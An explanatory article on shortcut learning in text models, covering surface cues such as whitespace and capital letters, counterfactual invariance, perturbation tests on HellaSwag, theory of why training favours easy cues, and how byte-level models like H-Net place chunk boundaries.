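# Shortcut learning from whitespace and other surface cues, and the trade-off between clean accuracy and invariance

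## What is a surface cue, and when is relying on one a shortcut?

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model relies on a rule its designers never intended. The model scores well on data that resemble its training data but breaks down when conditions change. In text models, the rule often depends on a surface cue, which is a feature of a text's form (such as its spacing, its capitals or a single word) rather than its meaning. Whitespace is a simple example. English puts a space between nearly all its words, so a model that has to find words can do very well by finding spaces, but can do badly when someone moves them.

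Sentence patterns can also serve as cues. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on a set of facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The correct answer to "Where is Paris located?" is "France", but a model also gave that answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning. Such nonsense usually did change the models' answers. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave the original answer in only 13% of these cases. But when the researchers replaced key words with their antonyms, it gave the original answer 93% of the time, the same rate as with synonyms.

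### What a text model learns from

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers fit it to training examples, each of which pairs an input with a correct answer, called a label. For a classifier of film reviews, the input is a review and the label is "positive" or "negative". For a language model, the input is the text so far and the label is whatever comes next in that text. The training program computes the loss, a number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this process many times.

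That procedure doesn't specify how the model should reach the answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a network that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives labeled pictures but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. Most waterbirds in the pictures have water behind them, so a network that checks for water will get most of the labels right.

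Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In the usual encoding, an unaccented letter or a space takes one byte and a common Chinese character takes three. Most language models don't receive these bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list) and gives the model their index numbers. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* that slight noise in the characters can change those numbers a good deal. Byte-level models take the raw bytes instead. This makes the sequences long, so many of these models group neighbouring bytes into chunks, and some learn from data where to divide them.

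To find out whether a model depends on a cue, an experimenter changes the cue and tests the model again. The change is called a perturbation if it is meant to keep the right answer the same, such as putting a whole sentence in capitals. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on the original test inputs, and perturbed accuracy is the share on the same inputs after the change.

Invariance is easily confused with robustness. A model is invariant to a perturbation if its output does not change under it, and robust if it still gives correct answers. A classifier that calls every film review positive is perfectly invariant to spacing, spelling and any other change to the text, but on a test with equal numbers of good and bad reviews it is right only half the time, no better than chance. Invariance alone is therefore easy to achieve, and a robustness score that rewards it without regard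 to clean accuracy can make a poor model look good.

### Stars, moons and X-rays

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them. Its toy example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these pictures by at least three rules: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules would pass a test on new pictures with the same layout, so that test cannot distinguish them. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between shape and position, the network's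 performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to sort by position.

People looking at those pictures would go by shape and call that the intended solution. But this preference appears nowhere in the training data, so the network could not have inferred it. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Their medical example, which is less artificial, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept X-rays from Indiana for an outside test. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network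 scored 0.931 on new images from the two training institutions and 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

At the two training institutions, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A network could identify the institution from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by institution alone already gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Within a single institution, where knowing the source doesn't help, the jointly trained network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

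Retellings of the case, including the one by Geirhos and colleagues, tend to feature a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image and that identifies the hospital. The network did use the token, but painting it out would have left the shortcut in place, because in NIH images an average of about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with near certainty.

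Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue. They drew samples of 10,000 patients from each institution, held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and changed only how the cases were split between the institutions. With 5% at each institution, the AUC was 0.739 on inside data and 0.732 on outside data. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on inside data and 0.641 on outside data. The outside data, from Indiana, had only 39 images with pneumonia, so those figures are rough, and the difference between 0.732 and 0.641 is weak evidence of a decline. The increase on inside data is more reliable. The more informative cue made the network score much higher there without improving its performance on outside data.

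### Would the right answer change?

A causal test is better than correlation for deciding whether relying on a cue is a shortcut, because good evidence also correlates with the label. The test is whether the right answer would change if only the cue changed.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put the requirement on the model into symbols. Let X be the input and Z the piece of information that ought not to matter. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. Counterfactual invariance to Z then means that swapping one value of Z for another never moves the output of the predictor f:

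f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

leaving aside cases of probability zero. This is a condition on the predicted label. Whether anyone should want it depends on the true label, and the formula is silent about that.

Veitch and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in the text changes the prediction, even though the reviewer's opinion of the film is the same. They describe two ways such a cue can still predict the rating in the training data. There may be a common cause; perhaps people who watch romantic comedies rate all films generously. The link may also come from how the data were selected. If the data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then horror will correlate with high ratings only in that data set. Both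 links can vanish when the audience or the selection rule changes. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst, who knows what the model is for, to decide whether a given dependence is spurious.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show how far correlation and causation can diverge. He was responding to Gardner and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that any simple correlation between a single input feature and the label in a language-understanding task is spurious. Every sentence in the grammar has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza / was not / too greasy", and the sentiment depends only on the last two parts. The grammar produces positive sentences about pizza and negative sentences about sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the other two combinations with probability (1 − α)/4 each.

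Suppose α = 0.6 and, for simplicity, that each half of the grammar always yields its intended sentiment. The four probabilities are then 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A model that predicts "positive" for every sentence containing "pizza" and "negative" for every sentence containing "sushi" is right 80% of the time, even though changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment. In a town with the opposite tastes, where α = −0.6, the same model is right only 20% of the time.

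The reverse also happens. Suppose positive sentences are half "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", and negative sentences are half "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". "Wasn't" and "delicious" each occur equally often with both labels, so checking the words one at a time shows no correlation. But removing the negation from a sentence flips its label, so a model that ignored negation could only guess. The antonym result of Shaib and colleagues is a failure of this second kind, since the output stayed the same when the meaning changed.

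Correlations alone cannot identify shortcuts, however large the data set. Somebody has to know which changes preserve the answer, and Eisenstein concludes that without such domain knowledge, spuriousness and robustness cannot be meaningfully defined. This requirement is less severe in practice because people often know some of the causal relationships, such as that the actors' names do not determine whether a reviewer liked the film.

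### Applying the test to whitespace

Spaces make a convenient test case because changing them takes one line of code. By contrast, Veitch and colleagues note that it is difficult to write a program that changes a document's sentiment and leaves the rest alone. Even with spaces, it is still hard to tell whether the edit has changed the right answer.

Changing the whitespace in a film review almost never changes the opinion it expresses. If a sentiment classifier's prediction changes when one space becomes two, the classifier depends on something irrelevant to its task.

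"The doctor is nowhere" and "The doctor is now here" differ by one space but have opposite meanings, so a model that gave the same answer to "Is the doctor in?" for both would be wrong about one of them. Without spaces, the two sentences become the same string, and the question has no single right answer. Deleting spaces is therefore not a perturbation in the sense defined above, because it does not preserve the answer.

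Programming languages offer a stricter case. In Python, the whitespace at the start of a line determines how statements group together; the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* describes how the language turns the indentation of successive lines into special tokens that open and close a block. Consider an online shop:

```
if paid:
    print("Thank you")
    ship_order()
```

Indentation can change what a Python program does. If the line that ships an order is indented four spaces under a check for payment, removing those spaces makes the program ship every order, paid or not. Spaces around a plus sign have no such effect, so `2+3` and `2 + 3` give the same result. A model of Python code therefore can't treat all whitespace the same way, because it has to be sensitive to spaces in some positions and ignore them in others.

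Ordinary Chinese has no spaces between words. Readers find the words from context, but sometimes context is not enough. For example, 美国会不同意 can mean "the US will not agree" or "the US Congress does not agree", depending on whether the third character stands alone as "will" or joins the one before it to make "Congress". A rule that looks for words between spaces finds no word boundaries here. The rule is unrelated to what makes something a word, but someone who used it only on English could go a long time without noticing.

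Whether reliance on whitespace is a shortcut therefore depends on the task and the perturbations considered. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with their bird example, where the water in the background is a distraction if the task is to name the bird but is the evidence if the task is to name the habitat. Splitting English at its spaces is a sound rule for text that is always properly spaced. It becomes a shortcut when the inputs include text with missing or added spaces and the model's answers change even though the right answers don't.

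### HellaSwag and its five perturbations

Work on byte-level models usually runs such tests on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built to measure common sense. Each item gives a short context, from a video caption or a how-to article, and four possible endings, one of which is right, so random guessing scores 25%. In one item, a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath, and in the right ending she gets the dog wet before it runs off again. Humans scored 95.6%, and the best model that Zellers and colleagues tested scored 47.3%, though current models do far better.

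The testing program usually scores each ending with the language model instead of having it choose a letter. The program attaches each ending to the context, computes the probability that the model assigns to each successive token of the ending, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. The ending with the highest average counts as the model's answer.

SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, had machine-written wrong endings, and the model BERT scored 86.7% on it. When Zellers and colleagues removed the contexts and trained BERT on the endings alone, it scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%. BERT had in large part learned to detect machine-written prose. For HellaSwag, they used a stronger text generator and repeatedly discarded the wrong endings that a classifier could easily spot.

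That helped less than they hoped. When Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the question text from HellaSwag or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, about 68% of model predictions stayed the same. Their figures for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, work out to 62% correct with the full question and 47% without it. Using another language model as annotator, they also found grammatical errors or typos among the wrong endings of 68.6% of the items. A HellaSwag score therefore reflects both common sense and sensitivity to clumsy writing, and a perturbation may reduce either one.

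The five perturbations come from Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, a paper that introduced a byte-level model of that name. AntSpeak puts the whole text in capitals and separates the characters with spaces. Drop removes 10% of the characters at random. Random Case sets half the characters in upper case and half in lower case, at random. Repeat picks 20% of the characters and repeats them, up to four times. Uppercase puts everything in capitals. Here is what they might do to a sentence of twenty characters:

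```
Original      She washed the dogs.
AntSpeak      S H E   W A S H E D   T H E   D O G S .
Drop          She wased thedogs.
Random Case   sHe WaShEd tHE dOGs.
Repeat        Shhe wassshed  the doggggs.
Uppercase     SHE WASHED THE DOGS.
```

AntSpeak puts a space between every pair of adjacent characters, counting the original spaces as characters, so the gaps between words grow to three spaces. In this example, Drop happened to delete a space and Repeat to double one. Random Case and Uppercase never change the spacing. If a model's only weakness were its reliance on spaces, its accuracy should fall most under AntSpeak, somewhat under Drop and Repeat, and not at all under the two case perturbations.

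Pagnoni and colleagues apply each perturbation to the context, to the endings, and to both, as three separate tasks, and report the average, which therefore combines different demands on the model. With noise in the context, the model has to read damaged text and predict normal text. With noise in the endings, it has to assign probabilities to strings like "D O G S", which rarely appear in its training data, so the comparison between the four endings may depend on how strange each one looks.

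In their tests, a Llama 3 model with an ordinary tokenizer had a clean accuracy of 79.1%. Its accuracy fell to 72.9% under Uppercase, 57.0% under Repeat, 55.3% under Random Case, 53.8% under Drop and 45.6% under AntSpeak. Random Case lowered accuracy by nearly 24 points while leaving every space where it was, so changes in spacing cannot explain all of that model's losses.

Nobody checks each perturbed item to confirm that the right ending is still right. Assuming so is fairly safe for capitals, apart from pairs such as "US" and "us". It is riskier for Drop, since losing one character can turn "now here" into "nowhere". Over thousands of items, such changes in meaning are probably too rare to explain accuracy losses of twenty or thirty points, but even a perfect reader would lose a little accuracy under some of these perturbations.

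## Why do trained models settle on easy cues?

A model can come to rely on a surface cue because the cue is the best predictor in its training data, so the most accurate rule for those data also uses it. Or the cue may be easy to extract, so training settles on it even though something else in the text predicts better. A short calculation can identify the most accurate rule, but only experiments can show what training does, and many of them cannot tell these two explanations apart.

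### The most accurate rule

Suppose a model must classify film reviews as positive or negative using two features, and half the reviews are positive. A content feature, such as whether positive words outnumber negative ones, agrees with the label in 80% of reviews. A surface cue, such as whether the review is in lower case or capitals, agrees with the label in 95%. The two features are independent given the label, so a review with misleading case is no more likely than any other to have misleading content.

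| Surface cue | Content feature | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% |
| right | wrong | 19% |
| wrong | right | 4% |
| wrong | wrong | 1% |

When the two features disagree, the cue is right in 19 cases out of 23, so the most accurate rule always gives the cue's answer. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a feature is right, lead to the same result. They are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the cue and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the content. The log-odds of independent evidence add, so the content can raise or lower the rule's confidence but is too weak to change its answer.

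This rule is right 95% of the time on new reviews from the same source, but 50% of the time if a coin toss sets the letter case of each review. A rule that used only the content would be right 80% of the time on both tests. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better training algorithm would change which rule is best.

### The first step of training

Logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers, shows how step-by-step training leads to this rule. Each feature is +1 when it points to a positive review and −1 when it points to a negative one. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a sum z, and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as the probability of "positive". When both weights are zero, this probability is one half for every review.

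Each training example pushes the weights in the direction that makes its own label more likely. The size of the push is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label, which is 0.5 at the start. The cue's weight gets a push of +0.5 from 95% of the reviews and −0.5 from the other 5%. For the content feature, the shares are 80% and 20%. On average:

```
cue:      0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45
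content:  0.5 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30
```

The cue's weight grows 1.5 times as fast as the other feature's. After one step, the model already follows the cue wherever the two features disagree. With further training, the cue's weight approaches 2.94 and the other feature's approaches 1.39.

So far training itself has added no bias, because the cue is the better predictor. Now suppose the content is right 95% of the time and the cue 80%, but the cue is written as +2 or −2, as if it took up more of the input. The first gradients are 0.60 for the cue and 0.45 for the content. The cue's weight is also multiplied by 2, so after one step of size 1 the cue contributes 1.20 to the sum and the content only 0.45. When the two disagree, the model therefore follows the cue, even though it is less reliable. Logistic regression recovers if training runs long enough, since the cue's contribution approaches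 1.39 and the content's approaches 2.94, but neural networks don't always recover.

### Easier but less reliable

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data sets with two features, embedded both in a 100-dimensional input, and scaled one up to make it more available. They measured bias as how much more a trained model relied on the more available feature than the best possible classifier would. Networks with hidden layers showed this bias even when the more available feature was right 85% of the time and the other 90%. Linear models showed little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and additional layers increased it.

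The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was the better predictor.

Trained models settle on easy cues partly because they learn them faster. In a standard approximation for very wide networks, the error along each pattern in the data shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time, and λ (the pattern's eigenvalue) measures how strongly the network responds to that pattern. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed for linear networks that features of the largest clusters of training examples have the largest eigenvalues, so training fits them first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result about which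 features are learned first, using a different simplified model of the data.

Large clusters also keep more influence after training ends, provided that the examples within a cluster vary. For example, two clusters might hold 45% and 5% of the data, with centres at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to each other. Under the formula that Lim and colleagues derive, the larger cluster's feature then gets 6.5 times the weight of the smaller one's if the variance within clusters is 1, but only 1.2 times if it is 0.01. This is compatible with the finding that linear models have little bias, because the formula describes the best linear fit to the data, so the imbalance comes from the data rather than from training.

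In other cases, training is clearly at fault. In Eisenstein's negation sentences, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label alone, but the two together determine it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studied a label with this structure, plus one simple cue that usually agreed with it. At the first step of logistic regression, each half of the combination would have a gradient of exactly zero, while a cue that is right 90% of the time would have a gradient of 0.40.

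If exceptions to the cue are rare enough, a network with one hidden layer provably approaches 100% accuracy where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even when the network has about as many training examples as it would need, without the cue, to learn the combination of features that determines the label. A rule using that combination would score 100% everywhere.

The network gets stuck on the cue because the examples it soon learns to classify with the cue then change its weights very little. Once the cue has reduced the probability of the wrong label from 0.5 to 0.01 on a typical example, that example's effect on the weights is fifty times smaller. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the input grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, some neurons learned the combination after about 500 steps, while others kept the cue.

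Theorists disagree about how general such results are. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives that training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours the correct features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learned the shortcut even though it was trained on random batches, but those batches were large (5,000 examples in the simulations).

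### Planting a cue in real text

In experiments on real text, researchers usually plant a cue in the training data, then remove or reverse it in the test data. Zhang, Pan and colleagues used this method in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) to measure how easily models learn a perturbation as a cue. They replaced a data set's labels with random ones, then perturbed some of the texts with one particular label, so that only the perturbation predicted the label.

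They tried eight perturbations on four models. When they perturbed every text that had the chosen label, all the models learned the cue perfectly. Differences appeared when they perturbed only a small fraction of those texts, down to one in a thousand.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on normal text with the true labels and tested them on perturbed text. The more learnable a perturbation was for a model, the more accuracy that model tended to lose. The rank correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 on film reviews, −0.82 on Yelp reviews and −0.70 on Quora question pairs. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that learnability causes the losses.

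On the film reviews, adding and removing spaces was the least learnable perturbation on average, and replacing letters with digits, as in "qui3t", was the most learnable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stray spaces disturb the tokens less. That reasoning doesn't apply to a byte-level model that has to learn where to split text, because a space is a direct and easy cue for such a model.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted subtler cues of three kinds: occurrence, style and concept. For an occurrence cue, they inserted "honestly" into all the five-star Yelp reviews, none of the one-star reviews, and intermediate shares of the rest. BERT's accuracy was 63.4% on a test with the same pattern and 36.4% when they reversed it. For a style cue, they had a language model rewrite reviews in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and accuracy fell from 60.4%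 to 33.3%. For a concept cue, they switched to beer reviews, where the task was to rate how the beer feels in the mouth and the cue was whether the review also discussed aroma or appearance. Accuracy fell less, from 78.8% to 66.4%.

Zhou and colleagues tested two cues that had the same statistical link to the label but differed in how easy they were to spot. On a data set of comments sorted by emotion, when they inserted "honestly" as the cue, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4% on the normal test to 20.3% on the reversed one. When they instead drew each insertion from fifteen phrases with similar meanings, such as "to be honest", accuracy fell from 91.0% to 50.2%. The drop was probably larger with the single word because it was easier to spot.

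Larger models were not reliably more robust. On the "honestly" test with Yelp reviews, macro F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally) fell from 0.514 to 0.472 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and from 0.723 to 0.161 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

### Capital letters and sentiment

Capitalization is about as shallow a cue as text can carry. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student workshop paper at the ACL conference on language processing, Singh (2026) added this cue to SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and varied the share of 2,000 training sentences changed this way.

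Trained without a planted cue, Llama 3.2 1B scored 93.2% on ordinary sentences and Gemma 3 1B scored 91.8%. When 99% of the training sentences carried the cue, these scores fell to 49.0% and 60.2%, though both models were almost perfect on test sentences with the cue. When 90% did, Llama already scored 14.4 points lower on ordinary sentences than on those with the cue, and Gemma scored 17.4 points lower.

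Llama may have fallen all the way to chance because the standard release of SST-2 is entirely in lower case, which makes an ordinary sentence look like one with the positive cue. A model that relied on case alone would call every sentence positive and be right about half the time. In such data, a 99% cue leaves about 1,000 positive sentences in lower case and only 10 negative ones, so the most accurate rule would also rely heavily on case. The experiment therefore shows how far a model will follow a strong cue, but it can't show that training favours an easy one.

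Singh compared capitals with two other cues. The first was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. At 99%, Gemma still scored 84.2% on ordinary sentences. The second cue was the number of words shared by the two sentences in each pair from MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. At 99%, Llama scored 95.8% on pairs where this cue gave the right answer and 81.1% on a balanced test.

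Singh explains the differences by the way the model represents the cue. Inside a language model, a text becomes a long list of numbers. Singh fitted two linear classifiers, called probes, to these numbers: one to predict the label and one to predict the cue. The weights of each probe define a direction, and the measure of entanglement is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two:

entanglement = |w_label · w_cue| / (‖w_label‖ ‖w_cue‖)

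The value is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case the model can encode the cue without changing its estimate of the label.

Singh then added an extra term to the training loss (a regulariser) to discourage correlation between the two directions in the model's last layer. These runs used 10,000 training examples, with the cue at 99%. The table gives accuracy on tests without the planted cue or, for word overlap, on the balanced test.

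| Cue | Model | Without regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker label | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker label | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |

According to Singh, the regulariser helps only where there is entanglement to remove. Without the regulariser, the final entanglement with capitals was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, but with speaker labels it was below 0.01 for both.

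Word overlap fits this account poorly. In Singh's measurements during training, entanglement was between about 0.06 and 0.15 for both word overlap and speaker labels, yet the regulariser helped only with word overlap. Speaker labels may have done little harm for a simpler reason, which is how the test works. An ordinary sentence has no speaker label, so the model has only the content to go on, whereas an ordinary sentence in lower case still carries the positive cue. All four gains are also exactly 10.0 points, which is odd. The loss of accuracy is easy to believe, but the regulariser's effect needs independent replication.

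Llama learned little from the exceptions, even though it fitted nearly all of them. After two passes through the 10,000 training sentences with capitals, it misclassified only seven, and about 100 of the 10,000 had no planted cue. But its accuracy on new sentences without the cue was only about 70%.

### Does modelling the whole text help?

All the classifiers discussed so far are discriminative and learn the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label, then picks the label that best accounts for the text. It has to predict every word, so learning a single cue cannot bring its training loss close to the minimum.

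Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that training a classifier to model the input given the label protects against shortcuts. One of their tests used CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of some identity groups correlate with toxicity. On the combination of label and identity where each classifier did worst, the generative classifier's accuracy was 61.4% and a standard discriminative classifier's was 53.3%. Over all comments, the generative classifier was less accurate, at 79.8% against 90.6%. During training, gradients on majority examples soon faded in the discriminative model but not in the generative one.

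Their results on artificial data were less one-sided. A generative method put almost no weight on the cue after only 16 examples when the content feature was consistent, but when that feature was noisier, the method did worse than the discriminative one both with and without the cue's help.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained two networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data in which the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy than the discriminative one, whether it had little training data or a lot. Irrelevant input features hurt it badly because it had to model those too.

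For a test on real text, Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite SST-2 sentences in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English. When style matched sentiment in 90% of the training sentences, the worst-group accuracy of a generative GPT-2 was near zero, against about 27% for a discriminative BERT. These two models also differ in design and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. The reported accuracies are also not quite consistent. The test assigned styles at random, so each style-sentiment group should hold about a quarter of the sentences. A model near zero in one group could then get at most about 75% overall, but they report about 90% for both models.

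On CivilComments, they report worst-group accuracies of 44.8% for pretrained BERT and 32.8% for pretrained generative GPT-2. The smallest generative model scored 0%, but probably not because of a shortcut, since its overall scores match those of a classifier that labels every comment harmless.

The two papers also report different results for a compromise in which the model learns to predict the text first and the label last. Kasa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was 54.0% with this method, compared with 42.2% for a BERT in the same size class. Li and colleagues tried a similar arrangement and saw no gain over ordinary discriminative training (35.4% against 35.7%).

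The two teams chose their final models differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Li and colleagues used a measure that gives the rare toxic comments as much influence as the harmless ones, while Kasa and colleagues used one that gives the more common class more influence. A classifier that labels more comments toxic will catch more of the toxic ones in every group, but it will also raise more false alarms. The evidence does not support the general claim that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts in text.

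### When two features predict equally well

To isolate what training favours, an experimenter can make two features match the label in every example, so that the data give no reason to rely on one over the other. Informal experiments in 2026 did this for 37 features of text, mostly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In one experiment, the model was trained to separate Spanish code from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, which were left out of training, it sorted them by language.

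For each of the 663 usable pairs of features, the experimenter measured in log-odds how far the model followed one feature over the other on the missing combinations. A single strength score per feature predicted most of the outcomes, much as ratings predict chess results. When fitted to all the other pairs, the scores correctly predicted which feature would dominate in the remaining pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes.

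Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for example by making every sentence in a passage a glaring falsehood, shifted the fine-tuned model's log-odds by 3.7 on average. The margin in clear-cut pairs was 10 to 30, so exaggeration rarely changed which feature won unless the two were already close.

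The work is rough. AI agents wrote and ran much of the code, and the experimenter gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. But the rankings were similar in larger Qwen models and in Llama and OLMo models, so they are probably not specific to one network.

The experimenter also added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labeled according to the weaker feature. The model then got the other missing combination right in 69% of pairs. It mostly failed where the features differed greatly in strength, and the addition barely helped against leetspeak.

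Even these failures don't prove that the model ignored the weaker feature. Suppose the task is to detect lies, and the training data contain lies in leetspeak, true statements in normal spelling and true statements in leetspeak. A model could fit all three by learning to detect lies, or by answering "lie" only when a text is both false and in leetspeak. The two rules differ only on lies in normal spelling, which are missing from the training data.

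## Why do models that learn to split text split it at spaces?

A model that reads raw bytes has four or five times as many units to process as one that reads tokens. On English web text, the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, averages 4.6 bytes per token. More units require more computation. In a transformer, the standard network behind language models, each unit also draws on all the earlier ones, so part of the computation grows with the square of the number of units.

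*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) compares several designs trained on the same text with the same computation per byte. A transformer with a tokenizer averaged 53.3% on seven benchmarks. A transformer that ran all its layers on every byte averaged 44.1%, because it had to be much smaller to use the same computation.

Many byte-level models therefore combine a small network that reads every byte with a large one that runs only once per chunk, so the chunk boundaries determine where the large network runs. Both the number and the position of the boundaries matter. Hwang and colleagues got an average score of 51.6% when they cut a model's input after every sixth byte, and 53.4% when they cut the same model's input at spaces and similar characters, which also gives six bytes per chunk on average.

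That second rule comes from *SpaceByte* (Slagle, 2024), which runs the large layers only after certain bytes, such as spaces, that usually mark the edge of a word. The rule is fixed in advance, so it needs no training.

Another method, used in *Byte Latent Transformer*, sets the boundaries with a separate model that predicts each next byte. A new chunk begins where the predictions have high entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 bits when the model assigns all the probability to one byte and 3 bits when it divides the probability equally among eight. Hwang and colleagues object that someone has to tune the entropy threshold for each kind of text.

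The remaining option is to train a boundary predictor as part of the model. The predictor could in principle put boundaries anywhere, but it often puts them at spaces.

### How H-Net places a boundary

Hwang and colleagues call their model H-Net. Its encoder, a small network of four layers, turns each byte into a vector of 1,024 numbers that also reflects the bytes before it. The boundary predictor then compares neighbouring vectors. It multiplies the vector of byte t by one learned matrix to get q_t, and the vector of the previous byte by another to get k_(t−1). The boundary probability is

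p_t = ½ × (1 − cos(q_t, k_(t−1))),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. The probability is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A new chunk starts at byte t if p_t is at least 0.5, which means that the vectors are at least 90 degrees apart. Hwang and colleagues chose this comparison because they expected neighbouring vectors to differ most where the context changes.

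Here is how the calculation might go for two neighbouring pairs in "the dogs", with made-up vectors of two numbers instead of 1,024. Each vector has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products.

```
"h" then "e":     k = (0.6, 0.8)   q = (0.8, 0.6)
                  cos = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96        p = 0.02

"e" then space:   k = (0.8, 0.6)   q = (-0.96, 0.28)
                  cos = -0.768 + 0.168 = -0.60    p = 0.80
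```

The "e" stays in the same chunk as the "h", and the space starts a new chunk.

H-Net sends only the vectors of bytes that start a chunk to the main network, a transformer that holds most of the parameters. It then repeats each output until the next boundary to get back to one vector per byte, and adds a transformed copy of the encoder's vectors. A small decoder then predicts the next byte at every position.

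A yes-or-no boundary is hard to train because a tiny change in p usually doesn't change the answer. To avoid this problem, H-Net adds p times the main network's new output to (1 − p) times the previous blend at each new chunk. With p = 0.80, the result is 80% new and 20% old. If a little more of the new output would improve the predictions that follow, training raises p. Another multiplier gives training a similar signal at bytes that don't start a chunk.

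Without some limit, the model could start a chunk at nearly every byte and lose the savings. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a second loss. Let F be the share of bytes that start a chunk, G the average boundary probability and N the target number of bytes per chunk:

L_ratio = N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)].

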